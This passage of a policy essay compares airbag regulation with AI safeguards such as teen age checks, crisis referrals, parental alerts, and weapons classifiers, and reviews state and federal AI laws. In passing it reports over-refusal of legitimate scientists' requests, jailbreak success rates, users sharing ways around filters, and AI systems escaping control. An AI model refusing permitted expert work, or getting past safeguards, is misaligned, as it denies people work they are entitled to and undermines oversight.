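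The benefit that should justify these harms is also uncertain, partly because the system misses many minors. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's system had classed about 12 percent of minors as adults. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a later test by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group with which Fowler is affiliated. Over a week, testers with adult accounts sent about 1,000 prompts that suggested they were teenagers, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They eventually wrote repeatedly that they were 13, but ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version.

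Both results can be right. A system that relies on users' habits may need more than a week to work, and adult testers may not have had a teenager's habits. But a 13-year-old who signs up with a false birth date could evidently spend at least a week without the protections.

### Crisis safeguards and California's law

State law also requires operators of some chatbots to respond to users who may be suicidal. The California Legislature's *CA SB243*, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can keep up a social relationship with a user. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. The law's extra protections for minors apply only to users the operator knows are minors, so it does not by itself require companies to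 estimate users' ages.

From July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the reports will include the number of crisis referrals but no personal information. That protects privacy, but officials will not learn whether a referral went to the right person or helped. An operator could raise the number by showing a hotline to everyone who says they feel sad. The law requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods but, as the Daily Journal points out, gives no guidance on which methods are suitable, so two companies' figures may not be comparable.

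An earlier version of the bill would have produced better evidence. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, it required data on how often users expressed suicidal thoughts or a chatbot prompted them, regular outside audits, and a public summary of the findings. Officials could at least have compared the number of referrals with the number of suicidal conversations.

### Do the safeguards help?

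Most of the evidence of benefit concerns what chatbots write, not what happens to users. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated model's responses met the company's own standard in 91 percent of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. This result does not show how many users felt better, called a hotline or stayed alive.

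Common Sense Media was already testing teenagers' accounts when OpenAI launched the teen version of ChatGPT on August 18, 2026, and it repeated many of the same prompts afterwards. Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay and more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But on prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68 to 58 percent.

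If the new version caused these declines, it made one kind of help less available to the group it was meant to protect. That would be closer to subgroup harm than anything in the age checks. But OpenAI may have changed the underlying model at the same time, and the testers had no comparison group of adult accounts, so they could not separate the two effects. A teenager who talks to a trusted adult may also need a hotline less. In the test, responses got worse on two measures and better on a third, and the net effect on teenagers in a crisis remains unknown.

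Parental alerts are meant to bring in someone who can help. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, and OpenAI may then send an alert if a conversation suggests a risk of self-harm. Proton, a privacy software company, cites a report that an OpenAI employee would review every flagged conversation before parents were alerted, with the goal of reaching them within an hour. Fowler reports that testers posing as teenagers talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour on newly linked accounts without triggering an alert. They received four alerts in all, each on an account with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later said the alerts could take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, but the testers had also seen failures well after that.

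A missed alert does direct harm only if parents rely on the alerts. Fowler worries that they will, and that they will watch their teenagers less closely, because OpenAI has promoted the teen version as safe. The test does not show whether parents behave this way, but the concern is reasonable for a safeguard that works less often than people think.

Alerts that do reach parents could harm other teenagers, such as those in distress because of a violent parent, or those who have told the chatbot they are gay and whose family would throw them out for it. OpenAI does not show parents the conversations, but a warning alone may lead them to interrogate their child. Teenagers who fear this could stop confiding in the chatbot, or open an account with an adult's birth date and lose the other protections. Similarly, a person who gets a hotline number instead of an answer might call it, but might also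 feel dismissed and end the chat.

These harms are plausible but still conjecture. To measure them, researchers would need to follow users after an alert or an interrupted conversation and compare them with similar users who had neither. They would need the same study to show that the safeguards help on average. For airbags, regulators had crash data from cars with and without them. Tests of chatbots' replies are more like the earlier laboratory tests of airbags, which could show that the device worked as designed but not how many lives it saved.

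### When the danger is rare

Any system designed to detect people who pose or face a danger will flag some who don't. The number depends on how rare the danger is as well as on how accurate the system is.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector correctly flags 90 percent of these users and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 people who showed such signs and 9,985 who did not, so about 88 percent of the people flagged would be flagged wrongly.

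The next table shows the same detector applied to two other tasks. The numbers of minors and of would-be weapon makers are assumed for illustration.

| People the detector looks for | Number per million users | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minors | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning | 1,500 | 1,350 | 9,985 | 88% |
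| Users who want to build a biological weapon | 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 99.9% |

Although the detector is equally accurate in each row, a user it flags as a minor probably is one, while a user it flags as a weapon maker is almost certainly a student, a scientist or a novelist.

The detector can still be useful, because the right response to a flag depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Showing a hotline number to 9,985 people who do not need it does little harm compared with the benefit of reaching 1,350 who might. Wrongly telling 9,985 sets of parents that their child may be suicidal would do much more harm, which is a good reason for a person to check first. If each check took five minutes, the 11,335 flags would take about 945 hours, or a week's work for 24 people. For even half the flags to be correct without human review, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to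 about 0.14 percent.

### Dialects, minority topics and second languages

The example assumes that every harmless person faces the same 1 percent risk of a false alarm. Older research on text filters suggests that the risk often varies from person to person.

One reason is the data that filters learn from. In 2018 Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Google examined comments used to train a filter for abusive language. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the abusive comments but only 0.5 percent of comments overall, because people often used it as an insult. A filter trained on these comments learned to treat the word as a sign of abuse, so it could flag a man for writing that he was gay. The researchers reduced the problem by adding harmless comments containing such words to the training data.

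Human labels can introduce a similar error. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that, in several widely used collections of tweets, people tended to rate tweets with features of African American English as more toxic. Filters trained on these collections reproduced the bias and were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English "offensive" as other tweets. Raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect.

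Schools try to catch cheating with software meant to detect AI-written text, but it can mistake the work of people writing in a second language for AI output. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for non-native speakers. On average the detectors attributed 61 percent of these essays to AI, while they made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the share attributed to AI fell to about 12 percent.

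An honest student whom a detector accuses of cheating is worse off than if the school had not used it, so this error can do real harm. But the study measured wrong labels, not how many students schools punished.

All these systems are old, and their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested newer AI-text detectors in 2025 and found that the best commercial one wrongly flagged almost no human writing, while an open-source one still made many such errors. They compared types of text and lengths of passage but not writers' first languages, so their results show that average error rates have improved but not whether the gap between native and non-native English writers has closed. Today's chatbot filters are also much better than a word-based filter from 2018 at distinguishing an insult from a man's description of himself,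 but a low overall error rate cannot show that they treat dialects and topics equally.

### Biologists and security researchers

The people most likely to trip AI filters against weapons and hacking are often the experts whose work reduces the danger. A virologist may ask how a pathogen spreads in order to stop it, and a security researcher may need to write an attack to show that a program is vulnerable.

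Companies can measure quite precisely how often, on average, such filters cause ordinary requests to be refused. In January 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described classifiers that check both what users ask and what the model writes, mainly to block help with chemical and biological weapons. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86 to 4.4 percent. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 the company reported that a newer version refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

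The effect on biologists could be close to these averages or far above them. Suppose 1 percent of requests concern advanced biology. A biologist would hardly notice the 0.38-point increase if it were spread evenly across all requests, but if it fell entirely on advanced biology, 38 percent of those requests would be newly refused. Under the same assumption, the later figure of 0.05 percent becomes 5 percent, still a hundred times the average. A company can find out which case is closer to the truth by reporting refusals separately for scientific work.

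Even a high refusal rate would not prove net harm. A biologist whom Claude refuses can look elsewhere, and is mostly no worse off than someone who never had the tool for that task. The harm would be greater in computer security if defenders obeyed the restrictions while attackers used other models, because defenders would fall behind. That argument is plausible, but testing it would require measuring how much the filters slow each side. The benefit is just as hard to measure. Blocking more trick prompts in a test is good evidence that the filter works, but attacks with biological weapons are so rare that nobody could detect a fall in their number.

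Companies have begun to make exceptions for professionals. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a program in which security researchers can verify their identity and meet fewer restrictions. The program helps people with an employer and a passport more than it helps a self-taught researcher who reports flaws under a pseudonym, or a student in a country whose documents the company does not accept.

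## What the airbag record suggests for writing AI safety rules

People who compare AI with cars draw opposite lessons from the history of car safety. Mashaw and Harfst (2017), in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, see the danger as too little regulation. After defeats in court and a public backlash, they write, NHTSA mostly stopped making carmakers develop new safety technology. It turned to recalls instead, and later began requiring devices that carmakers were already putting in many new cars. They think this deference to the industry's timetable "may well have cost lives" in the case of airbags.

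Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer also describe the harm from delay, but they blame regulation for the delay. In R Street's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, they note that Congress failed to pass two self-driving car bills in 2017 and that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. They concede that the bills would have prevented only some of these deaths. They want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, and they write that "real-world results, not speculative fears" should guide policy. With airbags, the real-world results included the deaths of children. Laboratory tests had predicted those deaths, but the tests might have looked speculative at the time.

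The blog post *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* argues the opposite. Carmakers called each new safety requirement premature and said buyers would choose safety if they wanted it. Technology companies now make the same arguments, so the post puts the burden of proof on anyone who would leave safety to the market. This account describes much of the industry's behavior fairly, but it is a poor way to judge any particular claim. Someone who relied on it in 1971 would have dismissed what Ford and General Motors correctly said about children.

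AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) is more sceptical of borrowing rules from older technologies. It cites the early law that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every car. Regulators knew about runaway horses, so they guarded against runaway cars. A crash test built around an unbelted man of average size had a similar flaw, because it covered the danger regulators had in mind and missed another. But NHTSA corrected that flaw by adding tests rather than abandoning them.

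Delay and haste both did harm, and the delay did not produce the evidence that might have justified it. NHTSA estimated in 1996 that airbags would save about 3,000 people a year once every vehicle had them, so each year of delay meant more deaths. Carmakers then put passenger airbags that could kill a child into millions of cars. A shortage of time cannot explain the design, because Congress required airbags 22 years after NHTSA first proposed them. General Motors was testing airbags with child dummies by 1972, but NHTSA did not require such tests until 2000.

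*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. Six choices in a rule's design could make this dilemma less severe: testing on the people most likely to be harmed, making separate forecasts for each group, requiring results instead of a named device, phasing the rule in while measuring its effects, investigating serious cases, and pairing exemptions with a date for revision.

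### The rules so far

Federal legislation on AI has largely stalled, so the main American laws come from the states. California's SB 53 applies to "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A similar law in Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, according to the consulting firm KPMG.

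The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

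The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is broader. Its most detailed duties cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and exams, and it has separate duties for general-purpose models. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in many cases until December 2027.

| Rule | Start | Incident reports | Outside audit | Scheduled review |
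| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Within 15 days | Companies describe their use of outside assessors | Yearly advice on definitions, first due by January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Companies describe their use of outside assessors | Recommendations from January 2028 |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Not among the four layers | Companies hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 | None set |
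| EU AI Act | In stages from February 2025 | Usually within 15 days | For a few high-risk systems | Yearly review of the high-risk list |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei (2026) urges Congress to go further and pass a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. These rules would restrict Anthropic too, which makes his warning more credible than a carmaker's complaint about costs, although they could burden weaker competitors more. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their chances may improve in January, when Democrats take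 control of both houses of Congress.

Most of these measures address disasters. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Airbags killed more than 290 people, but in separate crashes, so a car safety law with this definition would have covered none of these deaths. The definition makes sense for biological weapons and for AI systems that escape control, but it doesn't help detect an age check or a crisis filter that harms one group a few people at a time.

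### Testing on the people at risk

Until 2000, the government's crash test used only a dummy of an average man. A company makes the same mistake if it tests a biological weapons filter only on ordinary users' questions and reports one refusal rate for everybody. It should also test the filter on working biologists' questions. A system that looks for signs of suicide risk needs tests on messages from teenagers using slang, people writing in a second language, and people grieving for someone else.

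These tests are much cheaper than crashing cars. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless conversations from one group of people and 1 percent of those from everyone else. A company would need about 2,300 harmless conversations from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

A chatbot has far more kinds of user than a car has kinds of passenger, though, and a company that compares enough groups will find some differences by chance. If a filter treats everyone equally and researchers make 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent chance of showing a false difference, the chance of at least one false difference is 64 percent. Requiring companies to compare a long list of groups could therefore produce a lot of paperwork and many false leads.

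Engineers in the early 1970s could work out without such a list that airbags endangered children, because they knew that an airbag injured people who were too close to it. AI companies can likewise start with how a safeguard makes mistakes and work out who those mistakes will affect. A filter that reacts to the names of pathogens will mostly bother people who study pathogens, and a system that infers age from homework questions may misjudge teachers' ages.

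SB 53 does not require any of this. Developers must publish the languages a new model supports, but they need not report whether its safeguards work equally well in each one. The EU Act comes closer, because makers of high-risk systems must consider whether their systems are likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. These duties do not generally extend to the safety filter of an ordinary chatbot.

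### Forecasts by group

In 1977 the Department of Transportation forecast that its rule would save 9,000 lives a year, but it gave no separate figure for children. If officials had tried to estimate one, they would have found that nobody could, which would have been a good reason to run more tests before passenger airbags became common.

In a similar forecast for an age check, a company would estimate how many minors the check will miss, how many adults of each age it will block, and how many of those adults have no identity document to appeal with. For a crisis alert, the company would estimate how many parents the alert will correctly warn, how many it will frighten for no reason, and how many teenagers might be in danger from the parent who gets the message.

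Such forecasts will often be wrong. NHTSA had decades of crash data, yet its 1984 estimates were too high even for adults. AI companies have much less evidence to work from. Lawyers may also use a company's honest estimate against it in court, which could lead companies to publish ranges too wide to be useful.

Researchers could measure the errors in the 1984 forecast only because NHTSA had published it along with its assumptions. California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. To protect honest mistakes, lawmakers could apply the same standard to forecasts about groups.

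None of the current American rules described here requires these forecasts. Large developers in California must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, but they don't have to publish estimates of who will bear a safeguard's mistakes. Under the EU Act, instructions for a high-risk system must include its performance for particular groups "when appropriate", which gives companies considerable room to omit it.

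### Results or devices

The airbag record only partly supports the idea that a rule should require results and let the maker choose the device. This approach let carmakers develop gentler airbags. It also let them plan to meet the 1977 rule with automatic belts that owners could unhook, and for years it let them sell airbags that were dangerous to children. Both problems arose because the standard measured too little. The ignition interlock, which regulators specified by name, failed in a different way, because Congress banned it about a year after it arrived.

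For age checks, a rule about results would limit both the share of minors who get in and the share of adults who are wrongly blocked, without specifying face scans or identity cards. The rule needs both limits because a company could meet the first by blocking nearly everyone and the second by blocking no one. NIST already measures both kinds of error for software that estimates age from a face, so regulators could write this rule now.

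They could not do so for every danger. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) argues that "we do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI". Scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, so a company can present gains in capability as gains in safety. Arbel would therefore begin with rewards, such as tax credits for safety research and preference in government contracts, and delay mandates until researchers know what to require. The appeals court that rejected NHTSA's vaguely specified dummy in 1972 had a related concern, that a company could not design a product to pass a test that gives inconsistent results.

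Arbel's own example shows the limits of this approach, since rewards may help engineers invent a safeguard but may not be enough to get people to use it. Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959 and let its competitors use the design, but about a decade later only a fifth of Americans were wearing any belt. Use rose quickly only after states passed belt laws in the 1980s.

The state laws avoid the problem by leaving each large developer to decide which capabilities would be too dangerous and how it will respond, rather than requiring a particular result or device. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus is forming around published safety frameworks. ARI (2026) and allied advocacy groups disagree.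 In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, they asked for mandatory independent audits and binding standards written by the government. The signatories included Public Citizen, which had fought NHTSA over the speed of the airbag crash test.

The coalition is right that a company should not set its own pass mark forever, but an audit is only as good as the standard it uses. An auditor who checked a typical 1996 car against Standard 208 would have found it compliant, even if its passenger airbag could kill a child. Independent audits of AI companies' own frameworks could be just as falsely reassuring.

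### Phasing in while measuring

William Coleman's planned trial of about 440,000 airbag cars would have produced crash data before a mandate, but the carmakers abandoned it. Passenger airbags later spread faster than investigators could learn from them.

An AI company can run a better trial than Coleman's. It can turn on a safeguard for a random tenth of its users, compare them with everyone else, and have results in weeks. When OpenAI launched its teen version of ChatGPT, outside testers could not tell whether the new safeguards or a change in the underlying model had made hotline referrals less common. A staggered launch could have shown which one was responsible.

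Serious injuries are harder to study than the wording of a chatbot's replies. Suppose one user in 10,000 seriously injures themselves during a trial, and a safeguard would prevent a fifth of those injuries. Researchers would need about 3.5 million users with the safeguard and 3.5 million without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit. The largest companies have that many users, but they don't usually learn which users are hospitalized.

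Parents may also object to an experiment that withholds a suicide safeguard from some teenagers. The objection is strong if there is good evidence that the safeguard works and the company could protect everyone at once. It is weaker if the company was going to introduce the safeguard over several weeks anyway, because choosing the order at random doesn't lengthen the average wait. Random trials can't show that a filter prevents biological attacks, because such attacks are too rare for a trial to detect a difference and would do too much damage for regulators to wait for them to happen.

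Current rules have phases, but few of those phases are tied to measurement. The White House accord originally had no dates, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the six companies have now agreed to form safety teams, hire auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone knew whether its controls worked.

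Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This is closer to a phase-in that depends on evidence, if evaluators can use the time to find problems and someone has the power to extend the wait.

### Investigating serious cases

NHTSA's investigators examined individual crashes and discovered how airbags killed children. A team doing the same for AI after a suicide or a wrongful accusation of cheating would need the conversation, a record of what the safeguard did, the model version, and an account from the people involved.

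Private conversations reveal much more about people than a damaged car does, and an investigator who demands them may expose someone who has died or a family that wants to be left alone. Causes are also harder to establish. If a child's neck is broken in a crash that barely slowed the car, the airbag is the likely cause. A suicide usually has several causes, and a chat log cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Investigators could still find out whether an alert failed or a filter cut off a plea for help, and engineers could fix either problem without establishing why the person died.

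California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, with "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and the state's Office of Emergency Services must review the report. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's new oversight office can write rules requiring more information after an incident. The EU AI Act requires a company to investigate serious incidents involving its own high-risk systems. None of these arrangements guarantees an independent investigation of every serious incident.

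The public will learn even less than the regulators. California exempts the incident reports from its public records law, and from January 2027 the state will publish only anonymized, combined figures. If NHTSA had published only a total in November 1996, parents would have learned that airbags had killed 51 people, but not that nine were infants or that most of the older children had been unbelted. They needed those facts to protect their own children. Anonymous case summaries would be more useful, although they might still identify someone in a small town or a widely reported case.

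### Exemptions and a date for revision

Under its 1997 rule, NHTSA let people in four risk groups have an airbag switch, and it took their word that they qualified. An AI company could do something similar for adults it has mistaken for teenagers, biologists whose questions set off a filter, or security researchers who need to write attack code.

An AI company cannot safely take every user's word about who they are. A driver who lied to get an airbag switch mainly endangered the people in that car, but someone who lies about being a virologist could endanger thousands. The company therefore has to ask for proof, and proof of age, employment or a medical condition is sensitive. It can also be stolen, as identity documents were from a Discord contractor. Companies can reduce this risk by having a separate organization check the documents, keep them only briefly and pass on only a yes or no.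 The EU AI Act deals with a related conflict by letting companies process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems.

The state frontier laws give users no right to an exemption or an appeal, but they do better on revision. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. This matters because better training methods could let a company build an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations. But the department only advises the legislature, and the required review covers whom the law applies to, not whether the safeguards work or whom they harm.

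A date for revision can also cause problems. NHTSA's permission for airbag switches expired while some short drivers still needed them, and the agency has had to make exceptions ever since. A rule should therefore set a date by which officials must publish a review and decide what to change, but no protection or exemption should end automatically when that date passes.

### Where the comparison fails

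Older airbags kept killing children for years after carmakers began selling gentler ones, because the old cars were still on the road. By contrast, a chatbot company that discovers a harmful filter can replace it for every user overnight, so introducing an imperfect safeguard early is less dangerous, as long as someone is watching for harm. But the company can make a good safeguard worse just as quickly, so a test result may describe a system that no longer exists. It also cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

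Regulators also have less time with AI because it is advancing so quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in four years, models went from barely being able to program to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. NHTSA took longer than that to get from its first airbag notice to a rule that survived in court.

The car safety researcher Charles Kahane used a national file of every fatal crash to show that airbags were saving adults and probably killing children. No comparable file exists for injuries involving AI. A coroner may never learn that a dead person had been talking to a chatbot, and a student who loses a university place because of a false accusation will not appear in any safety statistics. An AI safeguard could harm a small group as much as the passenger airbag did, and no one would be able to find that harm in national data.

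People who misuse AI also adapt to its safeguards. A filter that stops 95 percent of attempts to get help with a weapon may stop far fewer once people share ways around it, whereas an airbag that works in a 30 mph crash this year will work in the same crash next year. Regulators therefore have to repeat their tests and keep some details secret, which conflicts with the openness that would have helped with airbags. SB 53 allows redactions for public safety, but a company could use the same provision to hide an embarrassing result.

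Users can also avoid an AI safeguard by switching products. By the 1998 model year, nobody could buy a new car in the United States without airbags, but a person who dislikes one chatbot's restrictions can open another within a minute. Suppose a safeguard halves the risk to users who stay, while those who leave move to a model twice as risky as the original was without the safeguard. If everyone started with the same risk, the safeguard would do more harm than good once more than a third of users left. The threshold could be lower, because the people most at risk may be the most likely to leave. A rule that applies to every major provider reduces this problem but does not cover models that people run on their own computers.

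The airbag record is least useful for preventing the disasters that SB 53 and Amodei's proposals target. Regulators learned from airbag deaths because each crash killed few people and left time to correct the design before the next model year. They cannot plan to learn this way from an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes control. No one in the main airbag disputes proposed to stop selling cars until the airbag was safe, so the history also offers little guidance on whether companies should build more powerful AI more slowly.
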